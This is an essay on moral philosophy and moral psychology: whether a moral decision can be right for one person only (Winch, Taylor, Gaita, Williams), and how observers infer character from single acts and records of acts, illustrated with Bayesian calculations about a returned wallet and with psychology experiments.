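Cowley, in *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability*, thinks that nobody has successfully refuted Winch. On his reading, Vere was legitimately struck by condemning Billy as the correct decision, Winch was not, and there is nothing more to their dispute. Cowley recognises that this sounds like relativism and blames part of the problem on Winch's ambiguous use of "moral rightness".

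The word "right" can describe either an act or the way someone reached a decision. Two doctors may both reason well and prescribe different drugs, even though only one drug is best. If Winch meant only that Vere reasoned seriously and honestly, universalists can agree with him. To disagree with them, he has to mean that condemning Billy was the right act for Vere and would have been the wrong act for Winch.

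The philosopher Craig Taylor offers a reason to think so. He believes that critics have missed Winch's central idea, which is that what is right for a person may depend on what is morally possible for her. Williams used the term "moral incapacity" for what a person cannot bring herself to do. A man who is afraid of flying may try to board a plane and fail, but someone who could never betray her friend won't try. If she did betray him, deliberately and knowingly, we would conclude that she had been capable of it all along.

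Some firm refusals are not moral incapacities. Taylor imagines turning down a job reviewing food at luxury resorts because he has chosen a healthy way of life. A friend could reasonably urge him to take the job and tell him he thinks too much about his health. But telling Winch he thinks too much about innocence would be a tasteless joke. Taylor concludes that an incapacity is moral because of the kind of value that explains it. He also suggests that we may accept another person's decision as right for him because it rests on values that we, being who we are, could never know in quite the same way.

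If people ought to do only what they can do, and Winch cannot condemn Billy, then Winch has no obligation to condemn him. This does not show that Winch would have been right to acquit him. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to hand over a runaway slave, but finds that he can't when he has the chance. Most readers think Huck did the right thing because slavery is wrong, and they would think so even if he could easily have betrayed the man.

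Some incapacities are disgraceful. A segregationist may be unable to bring himself to eat with a black colleague, and he too may learn this about himself when somebody offers him a chair. It doesn't follow that eating with the colleague would have been wrong for him. Taylor can answer that the segregationist's incapacity does not rest on a fundamental moral value, as Winch's rests on the value of innocence. This is a good answer, but it relies on a judgment about which values are fundamental, and that judgment is supposed to hold for everyone. So a personal verdict such as Winch's depends on some impersonal morality.

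### Error and self-deception

Winch denied that an act becomes right for someone just because he thinks it is. Vere could have been wrong about the facts, such as whether the crew would mutiny if he spared Billy, or about himself, if he mistook a fear of looking weak for a moral necessity. Taylor allows for mistakes about oneself when he compares some supposed incapacities to New Year's resolutions. The man who says he could never give up his healthy life may be deceiving himself.

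People can also discover that they have understood a situation badly. In *Moral Integrity*, Winch wrote that what a man makes of the possibilities he can comprehend depends on what man he is. Strandberg (2026), in *Moral Tegrity*, agrees that people's understanding shapes how they see a moral problem, but objects to treating that understanding as a fixed foundation. Someone can come to see that her understanding was shallow, or even that the place where she thought she stood "was not a place at all".

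The defence therefore allows for error and self-deception, but it provides no test for cases in which two people are well informed, honest and serious and still disagree. A universalist sees this as a gap, while Winch would say there was nothing left to test. Later conduct can expose a false claim of incapacity, as when someone says she "could never" lie to her sister and then does. Later conduct is less useful for judging a decision that comes only once, as Vere's does. In the novel, he dies of a wound soon afterwards, murmuring Billy's name, and the narrator says he did not seem to speak from remorse.

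### Gaita on remorse and moral authority

Gaita, an Australian philosopher, argued that nobody can take over another person's moral decision. An engineer who can't solve an equation may accept a colleague's solution. But if Ana put her father in a home and her only explanation was that a cleverer friend had worked out that she should, she would seem not to have grasped that the decision was hers. Sparrow drew on this idea in his argument about machines.

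People often rely on others' moral judgment. A young doctor may follow an older colleague's advice about what to tell a dying patient, and she may be wise to do so. Gaita's claim is still plausible if it means that she remains answerable for taking the advice, but much less plausible if it means that nobody else could know what she ought to do.

Gaita thought that remorse shows what it means for a deed to be one's own. Strandberg discusses Gaita's example of a man, N, who walks home past homeless people sleeping in doorways and occasionally gives money to one of them. If N heard that this man had died, he might think about it for a few minutes and then turn to something else. But if N had killed him, N might be haunted for the rest of his life by what he did and by the man he did it to, even though the victim is just as unknown to the world.

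For Gaita, remorse is a pained recognition of the meaning of the wrong one has done, and it attaches to the wrongdoer alone. If ten men beat someone to death, each of them has killed a man, and none can comfort himself that he bears only a tenth of the guilt. Gaita also made up parodies of remorse, in which a horrified wrongdoer exclaims that he has broken the social contract or ruined his chances of flourishing. They sound absurd because they leave out the victim. Strandberg takes this to show that moral concepts in general get their point from the people they are directed towards.

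Remorse is unreliable evidence of wrongdoing, since scrupulous people torment themselves over trifles and some torturers feel no remorse. So Gaita's account works better as an explanation of what it is to understand that one has done wrong than as a way of finding out whether one has.

He also thought that a speaker's life gives weight to her moral words. A man whose son has died may feel like throwing out a 23-year-old colleague who tells him that bitterness will only make things worse, but he may listen if a neighbour who has buried two children says the same thing. The neighbour's life gives him some assurance that she knows what the words mean when they are hard to live by. It doesn't make them any truer, and even a hypocrite can say true things about honesty. Hertzberg finds a similar thought in Winch, who held that people may use the same words in a different spirit and that their lives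 show what they mean by them.

### Williams on integrity and what one has done

Williams came to the subject through his criticism of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. In 1973 he described two men, each with a decision to make. The first, George, is a chemist in poor health who can't find work and has young children. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research much more zealously.

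Jim is a botanist who arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers him, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one captive himself. If Jim accepts, the others will go free, but if he declines, the soldiers will kill all twenty.

A utilitarian will say that George should take the job and that Jim should shoot. Williams thought this was wrong about George and probably right about Jim, but in both cases he objected to how easily the utilitarian reaches the answer. Utilitarians treat George's opposition to these weapons as one more item in the total, alongside his salary and the other chemist's zeal. Yet George has built his life around this conviction. Williams thought that asking him to set it aside whenever the calculation went against it would cut him off from the source of his own actions, and that this was an attack on his integrity.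 He also held that each person is specially responsible for what he himself does, so it matters that Jim would be the one doing the shooting.

Critics reply that integrity can be self-indulgent. If Jim refuses, he avoids killing anyone himself, but nineteen more people die. Williams agreed that there is something wrong with a man who refuses because he likes to think of himself as someone who doesn't shoot captives. But Jim may refuse because he is horrified at killing the man in front of him, and then he is not thinking about himself. Winch used Tolstoy's story *Father Sergius* to make a related point. Sergius becomes a famous holy man, and Hertzberg explains that as he begins to see himself through his admirers' eyes, his spirituality turns into a pose.

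Sincere convictions can be appalling, and a committed Nazi should become decent even though he would have to give up much of himself to do it. Integrity gives George a reason to refuse the job only because his conviction about weapons is at least reasonable.

Williams also looked at how people respond to what they have done. Suppose a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Any bystander will regret the child's death, but the driver will also feel what Williams called agent-regret, because he killed her. He may want to do something for the parents even though he owes them nothing in law. His friends will rightly tell him that it wasn't his fault, but they would think it odd if he agreed immediately and thought no more about it.

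Williams thought that calling the driver's feeling irrational, because he did nothing wrong and is as careful as he was that morning, took too narrow a view of what belongs to a person's life. In *Shame and Necessity* (1993) he discussed Oedipus, who unknowingly killed his father and married his mother. Like Hegel, Williams did not want to blame him, but he thought Oedipus's horror was intelligible because Oedipus had done these things. In his view, what people have done has authority over their lives, including what they did unintentionally.

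This complicates the constitutive claim. Oedipus chose to fight a stranger and to marry a queen. He did not choose parricide or incest, but he has to live with having committed both. Similarly, the accident is part of the driver's history even though it did not result from a moral choice. It need not change his character at all, though what he does about it over the following years probably will.

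### Three meanings of "my decision"

When people call a moral decision their own, they may mean that they are responsible for it, that their history affects what is right for them, or that the decision will change them or show them who they are. Philosophers in this debate often shift between these claims, but each can be true without the others.

When Ana signs her tax return, she is responsible for it, even though an accountant did the sums and the right figure doesn't depend on what kind of person she is. In the same way, Vere is responsible for Billy's death whether every captain should have decided as he did or none should have. Thomas cites Gaita's work as an example of the view that the personal side of ethics conflicts with impartial moral reasons. The two don't conflict if "personal" means only that nobody else can take over the responsibility.

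Few people dispute that, in simple cases, a person's history affects what is right for them to do. If Ana has promised her father that he will never go into a care home, she has a reason to look after him that her cousin lacks. Universalists can accept this, because anyone who had made the same promise would have the same sort of reason. Winch needs the more contentious claim that Ana's life may have made some options impossible for her that remain open to another daughter who made the same promise and faces the same facts.

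A decision can change or reveal someone even when what makes it right has nothing to do with who they are. Any prison guard ought to refuse an order to beat a prisoner. But a guard who has always thought himself a coward may learn something about himself when he refuses, and may find it easier to refuse again.

Changing one's character is also different from revealing it. Christian Ethics Today's *If It's Right for You Is It Right for Me* considers people who choose a way of life and say that nothing else would be right for them. It contrasts the language of decision, in which they determine what they will be, with Winch's language of discovery. Winch's argument mainly supports discovery, but someone who gives up medicine for music could be both discovering and deciding who she is. She may discover at the piano that she cares about music more than she had admitted, and after ten years of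 practising every morning she will care about it in ways she could not have when she chose it.

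## How observers infer character from a single decision

Ana's one-off act took a few minutes, but the neighbour who watched it may keep his opinion of her for years. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought it right for the opinion to outlast the act. Uhlmann and colleagues quote his remark that actions are "by their very nature temporary and perishing". Hume argued that if an act came from nothing lasting in a man's character, it leaves nothing in him that anyone could reasonably punish. Hobart, a twentieth-century defender of Hume, added that nobody can treasure an act, because it is soon over, whereas a quality lasts.

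Hume's claim that people deserve blame only for acts that come from something durable in their character is hard to accept without qualification. If a gentle man breaks a stranger's jaw on the worst night of his life, the act may not reflect any lasting trait, but the stranger still has a complaint against him. Psychologists have adopted a weaker idea from Hume, that people do treat acts as signs of lasting character.

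### The person-centred account

Uhlmann and colleagues describe ordinary people as intuitive virtue theorists. Their account makes five claims:

1. People want to know what others are like, as well as whether their acts are right or wrong.
2. They think some acts reveal more about character than others, and they give those acts extra weight.
3. Their judgment of an act can therefore differ from their judgment of the person who did it.
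4. Their view of someone's character affects other judgments, such as whether she meant to cause harm.
5. Some apparent errors in moral judgment are therefore reasonable in people who are trying to find out what others are like.

Plenty of evidence shows that people are curious about character. They form impressions of a stranger's trustworthiness almost immediately, and they gossip about the moral traits of people they know. Even young children, when they want moral advice, prefer an adult with normal emotions and a poor intellect to one with the opposite combination. The other four claims need more argument, and the second also needs a way to say how much an act reveals about character.

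### Calculating what an act reveals

The diagnostic value of an act is how far it should change an observer's belief about the character of the person who did it. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, provides a way to calculate this:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose Ana is either honest or an opportunist, someone who keeps other people's money when she thinks she can get away with it. The prior odds are her neighbour's odds that she is honest before he sees what she does. The likelihood ratio is the probability that an honest person would do what Ana did, divided by the probability that an opportunist would. Multiplying the two gives the odds he should then assign to her being honest.

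The numbers here are invented. Suppose the neighbour is initially 70 per cent sure that Ana is honest, so his prior odds are 0.70 to 0.30, or 2.33. An honest person who believes she is alone returns the wallet with probability 0.95, and an opportunist does so with probability 0.30, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.30, or 3.17. If Ana returns the wallet, the posterior odds are 2.33 × 3.17, or about 7.39. Dividing 7.39 by 8.39 converts these odds to a probability of 0.88 that she is honest. The same calculation works for the other things Ana might do.

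| What Ana does | Probability if honest | Probability if opportunist | Likelihood ratio | New probability that she is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns it, knowing she is watched | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.09 | 0.72 |
| Returns it, believing herself unseen | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.17 | 0.88 |
| Keeps it, knowing she is watched | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Keeps it, believing herself unseen | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

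If Ana knows that the neighbour is watching, he learns almost nothing about her character when she returns the wallet, because nearly everyone would return it. The strength of the evidence depends on whether she believes she is being watched. If the neighbour thinks there is an even chance that she noticed him at his window, the probability of a return becomes 0.965 for an honest person and 0.60 for an opportunist, and his confidence that she is honest should rise only to 0.79.

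Keeping the wallet unseen tells him much more than returning it unseen, because opportunists often do good things but honest people seldom steal. A return raises his confidence that the person is honest by 18 percentage points, while a theft lowers it by 56. Opportunists return the wallet with probability 0.30, so even if honest people always returned it, the likelihood ratio for a return would be only 1 divided by 0.30, or about 3.3. The ratio for a theft has no such limit. If honest people kept only one wallet in a hundred, opportunists would be 70 times as likely as honest people to keep one.

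On these figures, the neighbour should expect his opinion to rise modestly about three times in four and fall steeply about one time in four. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall cancel exactly. Bad acts do not always reveal more than good ones. Suppose that one very generous person in a hundred would give a kidney to a stranger, but only one ordinary person in ten thousand would. Giving the kidney makes the odds that someone is very generous a hundred times higher, and keeping it barely changes them.

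In the table, Ana comes out worse if she keeps the wallet secretly than if she keeps it in full view, though most people would be more shocked by the second. This mismatch arises because the calculation allows for only two kinds of person. Someone who pockets a wallet while her neighbour looks on might be shameless, which is a third kind, or she might know the owner. So the result depends on which explanations the observer has considered as well as on the arithmetic.

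Uhlmann and colleagues list similar influences on how much people think an act reveals about character. Theft seems to reveal more than a gift to charity because donors often want to make a good impression. An act seems to reveal less when it has several plausible motives, and more when it is rare or extreme or requires a sacrifice. Visible emotion can matter too. In one experiment, people thought better of an employee who gave a friendly smile when agreeing to help a colleague than of one who grimaced.

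### Cats, marble tables and racial slurs

If people judge acts partly as evidence of character, they should sometimes think worse of the person who commits the lesser wrong. Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011), in *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms*, tested this by asking 68 students to compare two men who had each discovered his girlfriend was unfaithful. One man beat up his girlfriend and the other beat up her cat. On average, the students rated beating the girlfriend as the worse act, but the man who beat the cat as the worse person. The averages were 3.04 for the acts and 4.47 for the men's characters, on a seven-point scale where scores below the midpoint of 4 were worse for the man who beat his girlfriend. The students also thought that beating a cat was rarer, but this did not explain the difference.

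Comparing the two men side by side may encourage people to look for contrasts, so the researchers repeated the study with 273 adults who each read about only one of the men and judged either his act or his character. Beating the girlfriend scored higher for wrongness than beating the cat (80 versus 73 on a 100-point scale), but the man who beat the cat scored higher for bad character than the man who beat his girlfriend (61 versus 51, also out of 100). These differences are modest, at 0.35 and 0.50 standard deviations.

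The character questions in this second study were about how cruel and sadistic the man was, and whether he had normal human feelings. A man who beats a cat may well seem more sadistic, because the cat had done nothing to make him jealous. If the researchers had asked which man would make the worse husband, the answer might have been different. The study shows that people can judge an act separately from a trait, but it is weaker evidence about how they judge character as a whole.

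The same researchers wanted to explain why the public gets angrier about executives' luxuries than about their larger salaries. In 2009, newspapers attacked John Thain, the former head of the bank Merrill Lynch, for spending $28,000 of company money on curtains, but his $83.1 million yearly compensation drew less anger. In the experiment, 81 adults compared two candidates for chief executive. One wanted $2 million a year. The other wanted $1 million plus a signing bonus worth $40,000, which was cash for some participants, a marble table for others, and a marble table engraved with the candidate's portrait for the rest.

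Participants rated whom they would hire on a scale from −3 to 3, where positive numbers favoured the cheaper candidate. That candidate scored 0.83 if he asked for cash, −0.54 if he asked for the plain table and −1.04 if he asked for the table with his portrait. On integrity, the plain table mostly just removed his advantage, as participants rated the two candidates almost equally (0.01 on the same scale). Only the portrait made him look clearly worse than his rival (−1.16). Across the ratings, the differences between conditions ranged from 0.56 to 2.43 standard deviations.

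Participants thought they could tell more about a candidate from his request for a table with his face on it than from a request for a high salary. This accounted for about a fifth of the effect on their ratings. The rest may have a simpler explanation, such as a dislike of vanity or a suspicion that he would waste money on other things.

Uhlmann and colleagues also describe an experiment on two bad managers, one who mistreated only his black employees and one who mistreated all his employees. The bigot harmed far fewer people, but participants thought his behaviour revealed more about his character. The likelihood ratio may explain this, because overwork or a bad divorce might make a manager unpleasant to his whole staff, but neither would make him unpleasant only to his black employees.

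Uhlmann, Zhu and Diermeier acknowledged in *When Actions Speak Volumes* that critics could fairly complain about examples as bizarre as beating a cat, so they chose a more ordinary case. They asked 82 American adults about two managers who were annoyed with a colleague. The first punched him in the face, and the second muttered a racial slur to himself. On a scale where 7 meant that the man who threw the punch was definitely worse, participants who compared the acts gave an average of 5.64, so they clearly thought the punch was worse. Those who compared the men's characters gave an average of 3.42, just below the midpoint, which means they thought a little worse of the man who used the slur.

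### Quick and slow decisions

An observer may also learn something from how long a decision takes. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, told 119 people about Justin and Nate, who had each found a wallet full of cash in a supermarket car park. Justin decided quickly what to do, and Nate decided only after long deliberation. Participants who read that both men handed the wallets in judged Justin's character to be better than Nate's, while those who read that both kept the money judged it to be worse. The effects were large, roughly one standard deviation based on the reported tests.

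Participants thought that Justin was more certain than Nate, and this explained why speed affected their opinions. Critcher and colleagues compare a moral choice to a tug-of-war. If one side is much stronger, the contest ends quickly, so a quick decision suggests that the decider's good or bad motives met little resistance.

In a second experiment, 553 students read about Pamela, a poor mother whose rich employer offered to triple her salary if she let him adopt her son. She suspected that his interest in the boy was unsavoury. Depending on the version, she accepted or refused after either three seconds or three days. Accepting quickly made her look worse than accepting slowly, by about half a standard deviation. Refusing quickly made her look better than refusing slowly, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The students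 apparently judged her little more harshly for considering the offer before refusing it.

The earlier calculation can also account for speed. Suppose that an honest person returns the wallet immediately with probability 0.80 and after a struggle with probability 0.15, while the probabilities for an opportunist are 0.10 and 0.20, which keeps the totals the same as before. An immediate return raises the neighbour's confidence from 0.70 to 0.95, but a return after a struggle lowers it to 0.64. If Ana struggled, he should trust her a little less than he did before she returned the wallet, although she did the right thing.

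But people hesitate for different reasons. Critcher and colleagues point out that someone may decide slowly because she doesn't yet see what is at stake, or quickly because the money doesn't tempt her. People who have thought about abortion for years may be unfairly suspicious of a friend who needs time to form a view. Critcher and colleagues' prediction also applies only when observers can tell which choice is the moral one, so it doesn't cover dilemmas like Captain Vere's.

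An earlier experiment by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues found something different. Participants read about a hospital director who could either pay for a sick child's transplant or spend the money on equipment. They judged the director more harshly the longer he deliberated, whatever he decided. Tetlock's explanation was that participants thought it was wrong even to consider putting a price on a child's life.

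Critcher and colleagues repeated the half of the experiment in which the director lets Johnny die, with 181 students and Tetlock's wording. Contrary to the earlier finding, the students were more punitive toward the quick director than the slow one, with ratings of 4.15 and 3.39 on a nine-point scale, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. A second version with different questions gave the same pattern, and the researchers concluded that the earlier finding was probably an anomaly. Both research teams expect people to admire a director who saves the child without hesitating, and participants in the second version did.

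### Sacrificing one person to save others

The director's choice is one of many cases where someone can save many people by harming or abandoning one. Utilitarians usually approve of doing so. Many other people approve too, but they may not like or trust the person who does it.

In experiments that Uhlmann and colleagues report, participants read about a sinking lifeboat and judged it right to throw an injured man overboard to save the other passengers. Yet they thought less of the character of passengers who did it, because those passengers might have wanted to save themselves. A passenger who believes in saving the greatest number and one who cares only about himself would both throw the man overboard, so doing it shows little about which kind of person a passenger is. Refusing would show more, since a selfish passenger has every reason not to refuse.

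Participants judged a hospital administrator who, like Tetlock's director, bought equipment that would save many future patients instead of paying for one boy's operation. They praised his decision but judged his character deficient because he seemed to lack empathy. Selfishness cannot explain this result, since participants thought he had acted on principle. They also rated him a better leader than an administrator who saved the boy.

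This last result suggests that "trust" may be too broad a word for what observers are deciding. Someone choosing a friend may want a person who would find it almost impossible to sacrifice them, while someone choosing a hospital administrator may want a person who could sacrifice someone if necessary. Both observers may have drawn the same conclusion about the man's empathy and disagree only about how much empathy each role requires.

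*Separate and unequal* (Adams, Ybarra and Schwabe, 2026) describes work by the psychologist Jim Everett and his colleagues as suggesting that people form better impressions of those who follow moral rules, such as a rule against killing, than of those who calculate consequences. An observer might reasonably prefer the rule-follower as a partner, because a rule against killing protects the observer too, whereas someone who calculates consequences would protect the observer only while that led to the best outcome. But a refusal to kill can also come from squeamishness or fear of prosecution.

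Observers may judge a person's character from a decision by guessing what the person was thinking. Critcher, Helzer and Tannenbaum, in *Moral character evaluation*, compare such guesses to testing a car. The brake lights should flash in response to the pedal, so seeing them flash is not enough. Similarly, a man who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one deserves credit for saving the five only if he was thinking of saving them. Observers can often guess this before he acts, for example from whether he has time to think or whom he can see. On this view, a situation the man did not choose can affect how good he looks.

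### When the judgment of character comes first

The person-centred account holds that people reason from the person to the act as well as from the act to the person. Participants in one experiment were more likely to say that a driver had caused a complicated accident if he was speeding home to hide cocaine than if he was speeding home to hide a present. In another experiment, participants remembered a restaurant bill as larger when a customer had deliberately walked out without paying than when he had forgotten to pay.

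Uhlmann and colleagues argue that such effects need not be irrational. If nobody knows exactly what happened at the junction, it may be sensible to suppose that a man with cocaine in his car was driving recklessly. This defence works when character helps fill in a missing fact, but it works less well for the restaurant bill, since a customer's dishonesty does not affect the price of his dinner.

The second study in *When Actions Speak Volumes* raises a harder problem for the defence. The researchers asked 249 American adults to compare stealing a car with privately defacing a picture of Martin Luther King. Some said which act was more immoral, then which showed worse character, and others answered in the opposite order. Participants who started with the acts judged defacing the picture more severely as a sign of character than as an act. Starting with character made participants more likely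 to call defacing the picture the more immoral act.

The observers knew only that the person had defaced the picture. They inferred from this act that he was racist, then apparently condemned the act more strongly because of his racism, which counts the same evidence twice. A neighbour would make the same mistake by deciding from one theft that Ana is greedy, then judging the theft to be especially bad because a greedy woman committed it. People can make this mistake even if they have good reason to care about character.

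### Does character matter more than the act?

Some psychologists doubt that people always judge character first. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, hold that people make moral judgments by sorting things into the categories of right and wrong, using the same mental skills they use to sort fruit from vegetables. Whether they sort the act or the person depends on the situation and their goals. For example, if a corrupt politician carries a neighbour's shopping, people can call the act good while still thinking the politician is a bad person.

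This theory predicts that people will focus on the character of strangers, especially strangers they expect to meet again, and on the acts of those they love. If Ana's brother learned that she had kept the wallet, he might say she had done something stupid, while the neighbour would be more likely to call her a thief. Several studies have found that people judge their friends more leniently than they judge strangers, which fits the prediction but doesn't establish that they switch from judging the person to judging the act. The two theories also overlap, since McHugh and colleagues agree that telling good people from bad is one of the main purposes of moral judgment.

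They disagree more clearly about moral dumbfounding, in which people insist that something harmless is wrong but cannot say why. The standard examples are taboos such as incest between consenting adults. McHugh and colleagues think people learn to call these things wrong without discussing them, and so never practise giving reasons. On the person-centred account, people struggle because they are defending a judgment about the act when they are really troubled by the person. Uhlmann and Zhu tested this by asking participants about a man who had sex with a dead chicken and a man who stole one. Participants found it harder to justify their judgment of the first man's act than of the theft, but easier to justify their judgment of his character than of the thief's. A lack of practice does not obviously explain this reversal.

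Punishment allows a more direct comparison, because a court can punish someone for his act or for the kind of person he is. In *The Relationship Between Judgments of Evil and Punishment Judgments*, Wheat and Goodwin (2025) gave 238 American undergraduates descriptions of crimes that ranged from taking the wrong umbrella by accident to sadistic murder. Each student read 15 of the 20 cases, recommended punishments and rated how immoral the act and the offender were. They then estimated how strongly each rating predicted the recommended punishment with the other rating held constant.

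General severity of punishment was slightly more closely related to the immorality of the act than to that of the offender. A one-point rise in the act's immorality went with a rise of 0.30 in severity on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.21 for the offender's. Prison sentences were more closely related to the offender's immorality than to the act's (0.44 against 0.20, on a longer scale). Support for the death penalty was related only to the offender's immorality, and weakly (0.13). Students who thought an offender immoral as a person were also less likely to think he could reform, while the immorality of the act made no significant difference.

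These results suggest that acts matter to observers in their own right, and that character matters too. People seem to base punishment on the crime, but to rely on their view of the criminal when deciding whether to give up on him. This division is sensible because judging whether someone can reform means predicting what he will be like later. However, Wheat and Goodwin did not manipulate any of these judgments, so they cannot rule out that the students chose a punishment first and only then judged the offender to be wicked. In some cases, the two kinds of judgment may be too similar to compare. When another group of researchers asked about people who short-sell shares, judgments of the act and of the person were almost identical.

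### Which acts prompt the strongest inferences

Adams and colleagues asked whether some areas of morality matter more than others when people judge a stranger. Their American participants read one-line descriptions of fourteen men, two for each of seven areas, including family, bravery, property and respect for superiors. One man in each pair did what morality requires and the other failed to. The first study had 60 participants, the second 104 and the third 142.

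In all three studies, property and equality produced the widest gaps between opinions of the man who behaved well and the man who behaved badly. In the second, they also had the greatest effect on whether participants would share a car or a secret with the man. Participants in the third study had to keep either a two-digit or an eight-digit number in mind while judging him, and the pattern was the same in both cases. People seem to need little concentration to make these inferences.

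Ana's choice involves a wallet, which is somebody's property, and people find choices about property especially revealing. The result for equality is harder to interpret, because participants may have been responding to how much good conduct each sentence described. The good man in the equality pair "showed equal kindness and compassion to all others", which sounds like a lifetime's conduct, while the good man in the family pair had only helped a relative.

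The studies also appear to conflict with the idea that bad acts reveal more than good ones. Participants were more willing to attribute a man's behaviour to his character when it was good, and more often attributed it to his circumstances when it was bad. Adams and colleagues suggest that people expect basic decency from others and are reluctant to give up that expectation after a single report. Another possibility is that attributing an act to someone's character differs from learning something about their character from it. If the neighbour sees Ana return the wallet, he may say she did it because she is honest, but his opinion of her hardly changes because he already thought so.

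Most of this research used American participants, and culture may affect the results. East Asians and Westerners both explain behaviour by a person's character, but East Asians give more weight to the situation. Tannenbaum and colleagues guess that this difference is smaller for moral traits. They cite an unpublished study in which Indians and Americans drew equally negative conclusions about an executive who received frivolous luxuries, but they regard the question as open.

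Some psychologists think children make these inferences before they can talk about them. Zeng, Gill and Sommerville (2026), in *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions*, showed cartoons to 160 infants between one and two years old. A yellow circle chased and hit a blue circle until a red square moved between them. Then one of the shapes divided four strawberries between two newcomers, either equally or three to one. Infants tend to look longer at what surprises them, although psychologists disagree about how much one can conclude from this.

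When the protector shared the strawberries, infants looked at the unequal division for 16.2 seconds on average and at the equal one for 10.7, as if they had expected the protector to be fair. When the aggressor shared them, infants looked longer at the equal division, for 13.4 seconds compared with 9.3 for the unequal one. In a second experiment with 96 infants, those who saw the protector again looked longer at the unequal division, but those who saw the aggressor looked about equally long at both.

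The first experiment also included shapes that moved at random and neither hurt nor helped anyone. Infants' reactions to these shapes did not differ reliably from their reactions to the protector. The infants may therefore have expected fairness from everyone and stopped expecting it from the aggressor, rather than concluding that the protector was especially good. Similarly, the neighbour's opinion of Ana would barely rise if she behaved as he expected but would fall sharply if she stole. In the second experiment, infants with both siblings and daycare experience distinguished more sharply between the aggressor and the protector than infants with neither.

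## How observers weigh a record of decisions and judge moral change

So far the neighbour has judged Ana on a single decision. If they stay on the same street, he will see others, and these may give conflicting evidence about her character. Suppose she kept the first wallet, thinking nobody was watching. On the invented figures used earlier, Bayes' rule lowered his confidence that she is honest from 0.70 to 0.14. Over the next few years he sees her find three more wallets and return each one, believing every time that she is alone.

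### Adding up several acts

If Ana's character never changes, every unseen return multiplies the odds that she is honest by 3.17, the likelihood ratio for that act. After the theft the odds are 0.17. The three returns raise them to 0.53, then 1.67, then 5.29, or probabilities of 0.35, 0.63 and 0.84. Two returns therefore fall just short of offsetting one theft, and a third more than offsets it.

The order of the acts makes no difference to this calculation. If Ana had returned two wallets and then stolen one, the neighbour would still have put the probability that she is honest at 0.63. Most people would rather lend money to someone who stole first and has behaved well since, and they can defend this preference if they think character changes. Suppose that between one act and the next, an honest person has a 10 per cent chance of becoming an opportunist, and an opportunist has the same chance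 of becoming honest. Before the first return, the probability that Ana is honest is then 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.86, or 0.21. The return raises it to 0.46, and repeating both steps gives 0.74 after the second return.

| What the neighbour has seen | Character fixed | Character can change |
|---|---|---|
| One theft | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Theft, then one return | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Theft, then two returns | 0.63 | 0.74 |
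| Theft, then three returns | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Two returns, then a theft | 0.63 | 0.28 |

So an observer who thinks people change should give less weight to old acts. This helps a reformed thief, but it also limits how far anyone can rely on a good record. However many wallets Ana returns, the neighbour can never be more than 90 per cent sure that she will still be honest when she finds the next one.

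In this calculation people change at random. The constitutive claim holds, more specifically, that Ana's choices are part of what changes her. An observer who accepts it still has reason to discount the old theft, because Ana has made other choices since. He also has reason to look at what those choices were, not just how long ago the theft happened.

### How people combine what they know

In *Forming Evaluations of Moral Character* (2024), the psychologists Justin Landy and Alexander Perry reported five studies, with a total of 720 participants, of how people form an overall view of someone's character. They used direct ratings of importance and process tracing, which follows the information people seek as they make up their minds. Participants cared most about whether a person was honest, helpful, compassionate, loyal and responsible. They then seemed to take a simple average of everything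 relevant they had learned.

In *How do we decide if someone is a good or bad person?* (Cognitive Science Society), Landy and Perry describe Sam, a brutally honest colleague who tells you that your new haircut looks terrible. On their account, people don't think Sam is too honest; they count his honesty in his favour and his lack of compassion against him, and give slightly more weight to the honesty. Participants thought that more of a moral trait was better even at exceptionally high levels, although the idea that one can have too much of a good trait goes back at least to Aristotle.

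Averaging would be a poor way to learn from a series of acts. Returning ten wallets gives the same average as returning one, though it is much better evidence of honesty. If Ana pulled a child out of a river on Monday and held a door open on Tuesday, holding the door would lower her average. But Landy and Perry's participants were combining traits, and a trait is already a conclusion about how someone behaves. It may be sensible to think of overall character as roughly the average of honesty, kindness and other traits. Landy and Adriazola (2026), in *The what, how, and why of moral character judgments*, still favour an average, but one that gives negative information more weight, and they say the research behind this is limited.

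Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2022), in *Different Algorithmic Models Underlie Virtue and Vice Attributions*, tested how people combine facts about a person into a moral judgment. They first asked Colombian students how many virtuous or vicious people in a hundred would do various things, which supplied the probabilities for Bayes' rule. Then 187 other people read seven facts about a student named Andrew. After each fact, they rated how good, how bad or how boring he was, depending on their group. When all the moral facts pointed the same way, a plain average best predicted the ratings of his goodness. An average that gave extra weight to the first and last facts best predicted the ratings of his badness.

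In a second study, 149 people read a mixture of good and bad acts, as the neighbour does with Ana. This time, a version of Bayes' rule biased towards virtue best predicted the ratings of goodness. For badness, the average weighted towards the first and last facts was again the best predictor, but only slightly better than a version of Bayes' rule biased towards vice. People may do something closer to Bayesian reasoning when the evidence conflicts. However, the best models had only a small advantage. In the first study's ratings of goodness, the best model's typical error was 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.320 for the random baseline model.

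Most such experiments last minutes, but people usually learn about a colleague or neighbour over months. In *Contrast bias, not confirmation bias, shapes daily impression updating*, Li, Daunizeau and colleagues (2026) sent reports to people's phones for six days. Some reports described a fictional employee, who might have listened kindly to a colleague or refused to help, and others described a holiday house. In the second of two experiments, 97 British adults with experience as managers received three reports a day about each. For some participants, the reports about the employee were all good for two days and then became steadily worse, until by the sixth day they had received as many bad reports as good ones. Others received bad reports first and good ones later.

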